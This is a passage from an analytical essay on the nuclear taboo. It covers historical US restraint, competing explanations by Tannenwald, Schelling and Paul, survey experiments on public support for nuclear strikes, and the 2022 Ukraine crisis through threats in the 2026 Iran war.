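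Moral objections were also common among senior officials. Robert McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, found nuclear use abhorrent. In 1967, a White House official listed ways to speed up the war and included using nuclear weapons to make part of North Vietnam a wasteland, but called it "virtually unthinkable". In early 1968, while a marine base at Khe Sanh was under siege, the American commander set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington soon closed it down because they feared a leak.

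Samuel Cohen, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, met the same resistance in 1965 when he described hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. These would use a small nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives, so the target would suffer only conventional damage. In one version, the nuclear explosion would take place in the United States. The planners found the ideas technically interesting but unanimously opposed them. If they had cared only about the damage on the battlefield, at least some of them should have been tempted.

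Richard Nixon seems to have felt no such aversion. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, and a few aides planned Duck Hook, a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge anti-war protests that October. Kissinger later denied that the government had ever considered nuclear use in a concrete crisis, but Tannenwald thinks he was overstating. She concludes that other people's abhorrence restrained Nixon, and sees little reason to think he would have held back if he could have used the weapons secretly.

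By the 1991 Gulf War, few senior US officials supported using nuclear weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its troops were massed in the desert, where a small nuclear weapon could have destroyed them without killing many civilians. President George H. W. Bush nevertheless decided in December 1990 not to reply with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. When the defence secretary asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." The White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that". Tannenwald interprets such remarks as a sign that officials had come to see nuclear use as contrary to their country's identity.

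The same war is her main example of how the taboo makes non-nuclear destruction look acceptable. American and allied forces used fuel-air explosives, which officers compared to small nuclear weapons. They also bombed Iraq's electricity and water systems, which led to many civilian deaths from disease and shortages.

One objection is that the United States was winning the 1991 Gulf War and did not need nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that it had strong conventional forces partly because earlier leaders had wanted an alternative to nuclear ones. That may be true, but it does not show what Bush would have done if the army had been in serious trouble. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) said that the United States had been "spared from temptation" in that war. He thought that a devastating Iraqi chemical attack would have created strong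 pressure for a nuclear reply. Bush's decision suggests otherwise, but it was never tested because Iraq made no such attack.

### A clear line, or a tradition

Schelling also called non-use a taboo, but he was more interested in how it works as a convention. People treat nuclear weapons as different because they expect everyone else to. Both sides can easily see the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, and once a war has crossed it, there is no equally obvious place to stop. He mentioned that people sometimes drew a comparison with a recovering alcoholic, for whom "one little drink" is too many.

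On this view, a weapon's size hardly matters. In the 1970s, some engineers proposed exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to generate clean electricity. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts reject the idea without argument, because they wanted even useful nuclear explosions to remain unacceptable.

Enemies can respect a line against nuclear use without sharing any moral beliefs, or even admitting that the line exists. In the 1960s Soviet officials denied that a European war could stay non-nuclear. They still spent heavily on aircraft for conventional bombing, which would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear. Schelling took this as an unspoken agreement to keep a non-nuclear war possible. He also thought the line became more valuable the longer it held. When Lyndon Johnson spoke in 1964 of "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear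 use, he was treating those years as an investment that a single nuclear explosion could destroy.

T. V. Paul puts more weight on reputation. In *Taboo or tradition?* (2010), a review of Tannenwald's book, he objects that a real taboo would forbid even discussing a violation, whereas nuclear-armed states have strategies for using the weapons and have considered using them in many crises. In his account, leaders deter themselves because they foresee that the horrific effects of a nuclear attack would damage the attacker's reputation, and their repeated restraint becomes a tradition of non-use. He thinks this tradition only partly explains the record of non-use, and that states could abandon it under enough pressure.

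Scott Sagan similarly emphasises prudence and the fear of setting a precedent. Tannenwald answers that prudence leaves out the sense of obligation that leaders expressed. A tradition of non-use is also more fragile than a taboo. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, points out that any violation ends a tradition by definition, whereas people can go on believing in a taboo after someone breaks it.

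### Which cases separate the explanations

All of these explanations predict restraint between the superpowers, so that restraint does not help to choose between them. Restraint towards enemies that could not retaliate shows that fear of a nuclear reply is not the only reason for non-use, but a broader practical explanation that includes scarce bombs, poor targets and the danger of a wider war could still account for it. That explanation fits Korea in 1950 and the Gulf fairly well, but it fits the spring of 1953 less well. By then the American stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187, and the president wanted to use them, but Dulles admitted privately that world opinion ruled it out for the time being. The practical explanation also fails to explain the reaction to Cohen's weapons, which fits either a taboo or Schelling's line.

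It is harder to tell a moral taboo from a reputational tradition. McNamara and Rusk are good evidence for a taboo, while Eisenhower, Dulles and Nixon fit Paul's account better, since they saw the prohibition mainly as a belief other people held. Some of the testimony is also ambiguous. In 1997, thirty years after the event, McNamara insisted that world opinion had had nothing to do with restraint in Vietnam, and that nuclear use was "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable", which gives a practical reason alongside the moral one. The two explanations also depend on each other, because nuclear use would damage a leader's reputation less if nobody else thought it was wrong.

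The expectations of non-nuclear attackers also provide some evidence. Paul found that Egyptian leaders considered Israel's nuclear weapons before attacking in 1973, but expected Israel not to use them over the occupied Sinai because Israel's survival would not be at stake. Deterrence theory could also explain this, since a threat of nuclear war over limited territory is hard to believe. The Argentine junta that invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 provides better evidence for the norm. It considered a British nuclear response and dismissed it, partly because Britain would face the world's anger. However, the junta also expected Britain not to fight at all, and some of Paul's evidence comes from interviews conducted eight years later.

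Most of the detailed evidence concerns the United States, and Tannenwald acknowledges that such a norm may work more easily there because it is an open democracy. The Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons in Afghanistan, but scattered guerrillas would have been poor targets. The historian Avner Cohen found moral as well as practical reasons for Israeli restraint in 1967 and 1973. According to CNDP's *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*, a summary of Tannenwald's later work, the norm is weak in Pakistan, and India is weakening it by drifting away from its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

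The American record supports a mixture of these explanations. Most of the officials involved recognised a norm against nuclear use and expected bad consequences if they broke it, but only some of them thought that breaking it was wrong in itself. When a leader has no moral objection to nuclear use, restraint depends on whether allies, voters and other governments would object.

### How to recognise a weakening norm

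If the norm depends partly on other people's reactions, it could weaken well before anyone used a nuclear weapon. Some of the signs of weakening below are much stronger evidence than others.

| Sign | What would count | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion of use | Leaders describe nuclear use as an ordinary option | In 1955 Eisenhower saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets like "a bullet or anything else" |
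| New justifications | Officials argue that some nuclear weapons or targets are acceptable | In 1957 Dulles wrote that nuclear use need not cause widespread harm |
| Changed doctrine | A state widens the conditions for first use | Russia dropped its no-first-use pledge in 1993 |
| Missing condemnation | Allies, other governments and the public let threats pass | None among these cases; threats and rumours of use drew protests in 1950 and 1968 |
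| Planning | Leaders prepare nuclear strikes for a particular war | Korea in 1953, and possibly Vietnam in 1969 |
| Actual use | A state explodes a nuclear weapon in war | None since August 1945 |

Talk of nuclear use, new arguments for it and broader doctrines are weak evidence by themselves that the norm is weakening. The Eisenhower administration produced all three and planned for nuclear use, yet the norm was stronger at the end of Eisenhower's presidency than at the start. Schelling's explanation is that a government cannot end a taboo by announcing that it is over, because a tacit convention exists in other people's minds.

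Deterrence also gives leaders a reason to sound readier to use nuclear weapons than they are. McNamara and Rusk privately opposed first use while NATO's official policy threatened it. In January 1991 the United States hinted at a nuclear response against Iraq that Bush had already ruled out. Silence can also make leaders seem less ready than they are. Nixon, for example, kept the planning for Duck Hook from his secretaries of state and defence.

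Words can still damage the norm if they change what other people will accept. Paul warned in 2010 that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had expanded the conditions for nuclear use to include prevention and pre-emption, which he thought was bad for the tradition. Schelling worried that leaders might use a nuclear weapon where it mattered little, to make later use easier. Bundy suspected that this partly explained Dulles's interest in atomic strikes to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam, in 1954. A lack of condemnation is therefore more worrying than a threat alone, because it would remove the penalty that held back leaders such as Nixon. If a state used a nuclear weapon and suffered no serious consequences, others would have even less reason to hold back.

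Restraint is weak evidence that the norm is holding if leaders had no reason to use nuclear weapons. It is much stronger evidence when a state is losing a war, has targets that nuclear weapons could destroy, and has little fear of nuclear retaliation, as was true of the United States in Vietnam.

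## What surveys and war games show about support for nuclear use

Dulles and Nixon both expected nuclear use to cause an outcry. Researchers have since tested whether the public would object, and their results seem to conflict. In a 2015 experiment, close to 60 per cent of Americans approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city. In a 2025 survey, 83 per cent said launching a nuclear strike on a populated area should never again be legal. American opinion probably did not change that much in ten years, and most of the difference seems to come from what the researchers asked.

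### Strikes with a military advantage

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) reports an influential survey experiment on Americans. Participants read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on an atomic bomb. Different groups read versions that differed in one detail, and the researchers compared the groups' answers. Participants were much more willing to use a nuclear weapon when it had a better chance than a conventional one of destroying the target. Those who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. The researchers concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear use, with few signs of a taboo. Fear of a precedent is closer to Schelling's idea of a clear line than to a taboo, but it could still be a durable reason for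 restraint, since it applies to any first use.

Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of Hawks*, ran a similar test in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. In their scenario, a terrorist group in Libya was preparing a chemical attack that would kill about 3,000 people in Washington, London, Paris or Tel Aviv. The chance of destroying the group's laboratory was 45 per cent with a conventional strike and 90 per cent with a nuclear one, and either strike would kill 2,700 people. In each country, a majority or near majority would support using nuclear weapons when they were more effective, though support fell as civilian deaths rose. Israelis were the most willing and the British the least, with the French and Americans in between.

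This design removes the usual practical objection to nuclear weapons, that they kill more people. Someone who cared only about the immediate results would always choose the nuclear strike, yet roughly half of the respondents did not support it. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that nearly everyone shares a taboo on nuclear use, but it also suggests that many people object to the weapon itself or to the precedent that using it would set.

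The best-known experiment, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017), tested support for targeting enemy civilians. In July 2015, it presented a representative sample of Americans with a version of Truman's choice in 1945. In the scenario, Iran attacks a US warship in the Persian Gulf in response to American sanctions, and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to Tehran, losing about 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. Close to 60 per cent approved of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians. Approval hardly fell when the death toll was 2 million, Sagan said in a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017).

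Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that an even larger share approved of a conventional bombing attack meant to kill 100,000 civilians. Some people who accepted the killing apparently objected to using a nuclear weapon. A large majority of those who favoured the nuclear attack said the Iranian people were partly to blame because they had not overthrown their government.

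The story made nuclear use easier to accept because Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons and the only alternative was a costly invasion. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, two political scientists who study the laws of war, objected that a real president would have more than two options. They also found that support fell when they first prompted people to think about ethical norms. Sagan and Valentino replied that a norm can prevent nuclear use only if it holds in such conditions. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* (2020), a published debate with their critics, they recalled that they had called for research on how to blunt the public's "disturbing instincts".

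Both sides have a point, but the story leaves out consequences that would matter a great deal in many real wars. Sagan told Washington Monthly that he would not apply the findings directly to North Korea, which could retaliate against South Korea, Japan and the nearly 30,000 American troops in the region.

### Troop losses and the "better bomb"

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues varied the number of American soldiers at risk, which Sagan and Valentino had fixed at 20,000. In September and October 2024 they gave versions of the Iran story to 2,957 American adults, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. In every version the United States would eventually win the ground war, and in nearly all of them a nuclear strike would prevent all further American deaths. The strike would kill 100,000 civilians in some versions and 2 million in others. Participants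 chose between the strike and the ground war.

About 14 per cent chose the nuclear strike when the story gave no figure for troop deaths and mentioned only political tension and public opposition to the war. More than 20 per cent chose it when 100 soldiers were at risk, although the strike would kill at least 1,000 civilians for every soldier saved. When 40,000 soldiers were at risk, 50 per cent supported the smaller strike and 36 per cent supported the larger one. A strike that saved 8,000 soldiers also received less support when another 12,000 would still die than when it prevented all the troop deaths.

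Slovic and colleagues attribute much of this to "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings about deaths don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. When troop losses were low, participants hardly distinguished between 100,000 and 2 million dead Iranians. When losses were higher, some compared the two sides' deaths as a ratio. One wrote that "100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok" but that 2 million was too many.

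Later in the survey, everyone could choose between the ground war, the strike that would kill 100,000 people and the strike that would kill 2 million.

| Strike offered at first | Chose it at first | Chose the smaller strike later | Chose the larger strike later | Total choosing a strike later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

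By then both groups had the same three options, but people who had first considered killing 2 million were more likely to choose a nuclear strike. With nearly 1,500 people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller strike apparently looked acceptable to people who had already considered a worse one. One participant called it "kind of like a bargain". Slovic and colleagues warn that advisers could influence a leader in this way, perhaps unintentionally, through the options they present. A US president in a crisis would also choose from a prepared set of options.

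People's attitudes to punishment also predicted their answers. The researchers counted how many of eight statements each person endorsed, such as support for the death penalty or the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Those who endorsed five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who endorsed one or none. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose a strike, but the gap was much smaller among people with similar scores. That comparison is partly circular because the eight statements also covered gun rights, abortion, the border and Confederate monuments, all of which divide the parties.

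Women were more likely than men to choose the strike in all ten versions where it would save a stated number of troops and reduce losses to zero. Men were more likely to choose it in the two versions that didn't state a number. This supports the researchers' view that concern for the soldiers explained the difference.

### When another country strikes

Dulles feared that using nuclear weapons over Berlin "would surely cost us our allies". In 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson and colleagues warned in a government-commissioned report that first use in Vietnam might lead Japan to abandon its treaty obligations. In *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, Schwartz (2024) tested this fear with four survey experiments in 2021, three in the United States and one in India, each with about 650 to 900 participants.

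Most participants read about a nuclear strike on an underground laboratory where the Islamic State was developing atomic weapons. The strike killed 1,000 civilians. Some Americans read that their own country carried it out, and others read that France, Russia or Pakistan did. Indians read about a strike by India, the United States or Pakistan. A second group of Americans read the Iran story, in which either the United States or Israel was considering the strike.

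Schwartz had predicted that people would be less tolerant of nuclear use by an ally than by their own government, but he found no statistically significant difference. In *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (2024), a summary for a wider audience, he puts support for strikes by foreign countries at 37 to 54 per cent. Participants were more critical of strikes by countries that were not allies or partners of their own, such as Russia and Pakistan. But Americans were also more critical of Russia when it used conventional weapons, so much of their disapproval was about who was attacking.

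When people condemn a rival's nuclear use, they may mostly be expressing hostility to the rival. Criticism from the attacker's friends would be stronger evidence for the norm, because it would more likely reflect an objection to the weapon.

The results do not show that officials were wrong to worry about their allies. Each version of the laboratory story had only about 200 readers, so Schwartz could easily have missed a real difference of five percentage points. His participants also lived in two nuclear-armed states, while Dulles and Dyson worried about western Europe and Japan. None of the targets in the stories had nuclear weapons. Schwartz thinks a weaker norm exists, since many people rejected nuclear use even in stories designed to show its benefits.

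### Why direct questions give different answers

People sound much more opposed to nuclear use when researchers ask about it in general. In July and August 2025, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst commissioned a survey of 1,500 Americans, with separate samples of the general population and of active-duty soldiers and veterans. In both samples, 83 per cent said it should never be legal to launch a nuclear strike on an area where civilians live. More than half of each sample also wanted much stricter conditions for any launch than current US policy sets.

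Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, asked 802 Italians in January 2025 to choose between two statements. Eighty-one per cent agreed that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and that using them is always wrong. Ten per cent agreed that nuclear weapons are simply more powerful and that using them is sometimes appropriate. Neither statement fit people who think nuclear weapons are different but could imagine a case for using them, so the 81 per cent may include some of them.

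Battistelli and Farruggia think that the two methods measure different things. They argue that a direct question elicits an opinion, a considered view on an abstract matter, while a story about a war elicits an attitude, which is more practical and emotional. This is probably partly right, but emotion cannot be the whole explanation, because some of Slovic's participants reached their answers by calculating ratios of deaths.

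A simpler explanation is that, in the stories, holding back means heavier losses for the participants' own side. When Slovic and colleagues gave no figure for American deaths, about 86 per cent of participants rejected the nuclear strike, close to the figures in the two direct surveys. Rejection fell as the stated number of American deaths from holding back rose. The surveys used different questions and samples, so the similarity could be partly a coincidence. But it suggests that most people start out opposed to nuclear use, and that many change their minds once they learn what their own side would lose by holding back.

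The UMass survey asked what the law should allow, while Sagan and Valentino asked whether people would approve of a particular attack. Someone could want a legal ban and still support a president who broke it. Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells found some evidence of such deference in 2018, in experiments summarised in Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022). Americans were more likely to support a nuclear attack when the president made the decision than when they made it themselves. Both vivid descriptions of what the weapons do to people and an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation lowered support.

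Support for nuclear use also depends on the available alternatives. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) described a war in which China and Russia were fighting Japan. In January 2023, they asked 1,046 Americans to judge ten pairs of possible US strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. The strikes varied at random in the type of weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths. Participants chose nuclear strikes over random alternatives 33 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the type of weapon made no difference. When a nuclear strike had a 95 per cent chance of success and a non-nuclear one had a 65 per cent chance, 76 per cent of participants chose the non-nuclear strike.

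This is nearly the opposite of what Press, Sagan and Valentino found. Allison and colleagues suggest that including a wider range of weapons, from cyber attacks to germs, made people less willing to accept nuclear ones. Another likely reason is that both targets were nuclear powers. The researchers held the stated number of deaths constant, but participants may still have expected nuclear retaliation. That fear does not easily explain why people disliked chemical and biological weapons almost as much. Participants seem to have had some aversion to whole categories of weapon, as Tannenwald would expect, though the experiment cannot show how much of their aversion to nuclear weapons was moral.

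### Whether opinion is changing

A single survey can show that aversion to nuclear use is weak, but it cannot show whether that aversion has changed over time. Battistelli and Farruggia describe the nuclear taboo as eroding, while Carpenter, who directs the lab behind the UMass survey, thinks recent nuclear threats may be strengthening the public's desire for safeguards. Neither survey can show which view is right, because neither includes earlier answers to the same questions.

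The longest comparison is between polls about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans said they approved of the bombings, while in 2015 only 46 per cent said that dropping the bombs had been the right thing to do. Sagan and Valentino doubt that Americans had become much less willing to use nuclear weapons, because these polls did not make people choose between killing Japanese civilians and losing American soldiers. Their Iran experiment was meant to pose a similar choice. But nobody ran such an experiment in 1945, so they cannot show that willingness stayed the same.

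Responses to the Iran story can also be compared over a shorter period. Close to 60 per cent approved of the nuclear attack in 2015, while support in 2024 was no higher than 50 per cent, even with twice as many soldiers at risk. This is weak evidence of a decline. In 2015 Sagan and Valentino counted people who approved of the attack, while in 2024 Slovic and colleagues counted people who preferred it to the ground war, and some people may approve of an attack without preferring it. The later sample was also a paid online panel that was not representative of the population. Both surveys predate the 2026 war with Iran, which may have changed how Americans respond to the story.

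The best evidence on whether support for nuclear use has changed recently comes from Russia. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians were much more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than a conventional one in an imagined war with NATO in the Baltic states. They later ran another experiment on a representative sample of Russians. *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, Peace Research Center Prague's summary of the new study, reports that approval of nuclear use against NATO had not changed significantly, despite the war and repeated calls for nuclear strikes from prominent Russians.

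Smetana and Onderco think the average may have stayed stable because talk of nuclear use made it seem more normal, while Russians also became more worried about NATO's retaliation. If so, the stable average is less reassuring, because approval could rise if people stopped expecting retaliation. However, Russians disapproved about as much of nuclear use in a conflict over Crimea, although Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. That could reflect a more general aversion, or an expectation that NATO would respond anyway. People in wartime Russia may also hesitate to tell a pollster what they think, though it is unclear which way this would bias the answers.

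Battistelli and Farruggia note that Germans and Dutch people have gone from opposing NATO nuclear weapons on their soil to supporting them. The shift probably reflects people's views on deterrence more than their views on the norm of non-use, since someone can want the weapons nearby in the hope that nobody will ever fire them.

### Whether leaders follow the public

If a president had only a few minutes to respond to a warning of attack, public opinion could influence the response only through what the president already believed about it. Public opinion has more chance to affect a slow decision, such as whether to use a nuclear weapon to avoid losing a conventional war. Michal Smetana and colleagues found in 2025 that public preferences can affect policymakers' willingness to support nuclear use, according to Allison and colleagues. Other researchers have found similar effects for ordinary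 military force. Israeli members of parliament were more willing to use force when they learned that the public supported it, and military officers were more wary of recommending force when the public opposed it.

Public opinion can strengthen or weaken a leader's restraint. A public that accepts nuclear use to save its soldiers could weaken it, and Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion would be unlikely to seriously constrain a president in wartime. That may underestimate the influence of a determined minority, such as the protesters who helped persuade Nixon to cancel Duck Hook. Slovic and colleagues found that people who chose the ground war held their preference fairly strongly when up to 1,000 soldiers were at risk, but less strongly as the losses grew. Public opposition to using nuclear weapons would therefore probably be weakest in a war that was going badly, when leaders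 would be most tempted to use them.

Officials may also differ from the public. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, pointed out in a seminar announced by Harvard's Belfer Center that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. His paper *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines declassified records of Cold War games, in which senior US officials played the roles of governments in imagined crises that could lead to nuclear war. The players chose not to launch nuclear attacks, partly because they wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation, worried about their reputations, or thought conventional weapons would work better. In one game, players mentioned "world revulsion" at nuclear use.

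War games come closer to a real decision than surveys because experienced officials have to argue with colleagues and respond to an opponent's moves. They still lack real deaths and fear, and players may want to look responsible to their peers. The records also cover only American officials during the Cold War and cannot show what a particular president would do today.

The players' reasons fit a tradition of non-use better than a taboo. They seem to have weighed nuclear use and rejected it because of its likely results, much as many survey participants did. But the officials who played the war games expected nuclear use to have serious harmful consequences, whereas participants in the Iran experiments read that it would save American lives and end the war. Officials who believed something similar might be less restrained than Pauly's players.

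## Nuclear threats and restraint since 2022

Participants in Pauly's war games and the survey experiments had no real weapons to use. Since 2022, Russia and the United States have each gone to war against a country without nuclear weapons. The leaders of both have threatened enormous destruction, but neither country has used a nuclear weapon. These wars are the best recent evidence on whether the norm of non-use is weakening, because several warning signs have appeared since they began: open talk of nuclear use, a doctrine that permits it in more circumstances, new arguments for smaller nuclear weapons and, in Russia's case, apparently some planning for nuclear use.

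### Ukraine in the autumn of 2022

Russia made nuclear threats from the start of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich (2026) notes that Horovitz and Stolze's (2023) chronology of the threats and the international responses fills 257 pages, though it ends in June 2023. According to *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), an analysis from the Berlin research institute SWP, Moscow wanted to keep the United States and Europe from getting more involved and to make them reduce their support. Many Western governments saw the threats as an abuse of deterrence, because Russia was using its arsenal to protect a war of conquest.

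The threats looked more serious in September, when Russia was losing. Ukrainian forces had just routed the Russians near Kharkiv and were advancing on Kherson, a southern city where about 30,000 Russian troops had the Dnipro River behind them. On 21 September President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would defend its territorial integrity by all available means and that he was not bluffing. Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson, to be part of Russia. Ethik und Militär (2022), a German journal of military ethics, pointed out that this let Moscow present the war as a defence of Russian territory and Western support for Ukraine as aggression against Russia.

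American intelligence was meanwhile intercepting frequent conversations about nuclear weapons within the Russian military, according to *Biden's Armageddon Moment* (Sanger, 2024), which reconstructed the crisis for *The New York Times* from 18 months of interviews with officials. Some of the conversations were just chatter, but others involved the units that would have to move the weapons, and one of Russia's most senior commanders discussed the logistics of a nuclear explosion on the battlefield. Another *Times* report, relayed by the Ukrainian site 112.ua, says General Sergey Surovikin was intercepted talking about using tactical nuclear weapons to stop Ukrainian troops from crossing the Dnipro and reaching Crimea. American intelligence saw no sign that anyone was moving nuclear weapons.

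On 6 October 2022, President Joe Biden told a group of Democratic donors that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis, the Associated Press (2022) reported. The next day, the agency's *Biden's 'Armageddon' talk edges beyond bounds of US intel* (2022) suggested that his warning went further than the intelligence. Sanger's interviews suggest that officials were more worried than they admitted at the time. Officials also disagreed about what an intelligence analysis of Russian discussions of nuclear war meant, according to Bugos's *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* (2022). Woodward, in *Excerpts From 'War'*, quotes the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, calling people who dismissed the danger naive.

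### A conditional estimate

People often repeat the US intelligence estimate of a 50 per cent chance of Russian nuclear use without its condition, which differs between accounts. In Sanger's account, the CIA warned that the likelihood might rise to 50 per cent or higher if Ukrainian forces broke through the Russian lines and looked as if they might try to retake Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014. According to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, the journalist Bob Woodward's 2024 book *War* gives a 50 per cent chance if Ukrainian forces surrounded the 30,000 Russian troops at Kherson. The report relayed by 112.ua refers more generally to a collapse of the Russian defences.

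These versions are compatible, since a disaster at Kherson could have opened the way to Crimea. The assessment is still secret, so it is unclear whether the reporters were describing one estimate or several. The overall chance of nuclear use must have been lower than 50 per cent unless a Russian collapse was certain. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose analysts gave a collapse a 1 in 5 chance, and put the chance of nuclear use at 50 per cent if it happened and 5 per cent if it did not. The overall risk would then have been 14 per cent. Woodward writes that the estimate rose from 5 per cent to 10 and then to 50, but the first two figures may be overall estimates and the last a conditional one.

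Neither condition was met. In early November Russia withdrew its troops across the Dnipro, and most of them escaped. The absence of a nuclear strike therefore doesn't show that the estimate was too high, or what Putin would have done if the troops had been trapped. Sanger adds that nobody in Washington knew how to judge the estimate's accuracy. Still, the withdrawal is some evidence of restraint. Putin gave up the only regional capital his army had captured since February, six weeks after declaring it Russian, although he had threatened to defend such territory by all available means.

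### Who warned Russia, and when

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 October | The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, warns his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu |
| 26 October | India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, tells Shoigu that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons |
| 27 October | Putin says Russia has no political or military need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine |
| 4 November | China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly opposes the use or threat of nuclear weapons while hosting the German chancellor |
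| 11 November | Russia completes its withdrawal from Kherson |
| 14 November | The CIA director, William Burns, meets Russia's foreign intelligence chief; Biden meets Xi |
| 16 November | The G20 leaders' declaration calls the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible" |

Austin told Shoigu that the world would see nuclear use on any scale as a "world-changing event". He said the United States would reconsider its limits on weapons for Ukraine, and that China, India, Turkey and Israel would isolate Russia. Officials in Washington had decided to respond to a Russian nuclear strike dramatically but without nuclear weapons, perhaps with a conventional attack on the units responsible. They feared that a weaker response would encourage every other authoritarian leader with nuclear weapons.

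The warnings from Beijing and Delhi are better evidence of the norm than the American ones. Schwartz found that people judge a rival's nuclear use more harshly than a friend's, and the United States was already arming Russia's enemy. China and India had stayed on good terms with Moscow and had more to lose by criticising it. But they also had practical reasons to fear a nuclear war, and China needed some persuading. The Americans had prepared the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, to brief Xi on the intelligence and ask for a statement. It is unclear what Xi told Putin privately.

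Russia, a G20 member, accepted the declaration, which matters because the text covered nuclear threats as well as use. But the declaration, Biden's meeting with Xi and Burns's meeting all came after the withdrawal from Kherson, so they could only have affected later decisions and cannot explain why Russia did not use nuclear weapons while its troops there were in danger. Burns told Sanger that the Russian intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, had sworn that Putin did not intend to use a nuclear weapon.

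In *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, Kühn (2025) compares the main theories of non-use with the events and finds that all of them can explain the outcome to some degree. Deterrence and the taboo stand out, but there is no verifiable evidence to decide between the theories. Austin's call shows why deterrence and the taboo are hard to separate. He threatened Russia with consequences, as deterrence requires, but one of them was isolation by countries that would object to nuclear use. In *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis*, Kühn (2026) sets out how much about the crisis remains contested.

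Russia probably benefited from its nuclear threats even though it never carried them out. The Biden administration limited the weapons it gave Ukraine and long refused to let Ukrainian forces fire American missiles deep into Russia, because it feared escalation. According to a report relayed by 112.ua, Biden's advisers wondered whether they would have to press Ukraine to slow its advance. Other governments could conclude that nuclear threats help to keep outsiders out of a war. Budjeryn (2022), in *Distressing a system in distress*, argued that Russia's threats had serious implications for the whole system of deterrence and restraint.

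### Russia's doctrine of November 2024

Putin kept making threats after accepting the G20 declaration. In February 2024 he warned NATO countries that helping Ukraine strike Russian territory, or sending their own troops, risked a nuclear conflict and "the destruction of civilization". In September he said Russia would treat a conventional attack supported by a nuclear power as a joint attack. On 19 November he included this in a new version of Russia's nuclear doctrine.

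According to Meduza, a Russian news site in exile, the previous version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only when the attack threatened "the existence of the state itself". The new one allows it when a conventional attack creates a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with the participation or support of a nuclear one as a joint attack. Territorial integrity is a much lower threshold than survival, since a country can lose a border district and still exist.

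The new doctrine was tested on the day Putin approved it, when Ukraine fired American ATACMS missiles into Russia with Biden's permission. Ukraine had the support of three nuclear powers and was occupying part of Russia's Kursk region. Two days later Russia responded by firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, which can carry nuclear warheads but carried none. The Kyiv Independent, citing Reuters, reported that US intelligence assessments over the previous seven months had consistently found that letting Ukraine use the missiles would not change Russia's nuclear calculations.

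The doctrine describes when Russia may use nuclear weapons but does not commit it to using them. Some of its conditions were arguably met already, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons, so the change is weak evidence that Russia became readier to use them. The change could still matter in a later crisis, because officers who favoured nuclear use could cite the published text, and opponents could no longer argue that Russia's own policy reserved nuclear weapons for threats to the state's survival.

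### Threats and denials in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. By early April American forces were bombing bridges and other civilian infrastructure, and President Donald Trump was threatening the power grid. On 6 April he said the United States could take out the entire country in one night. The next morning he wrote on his social media site, "A whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again."

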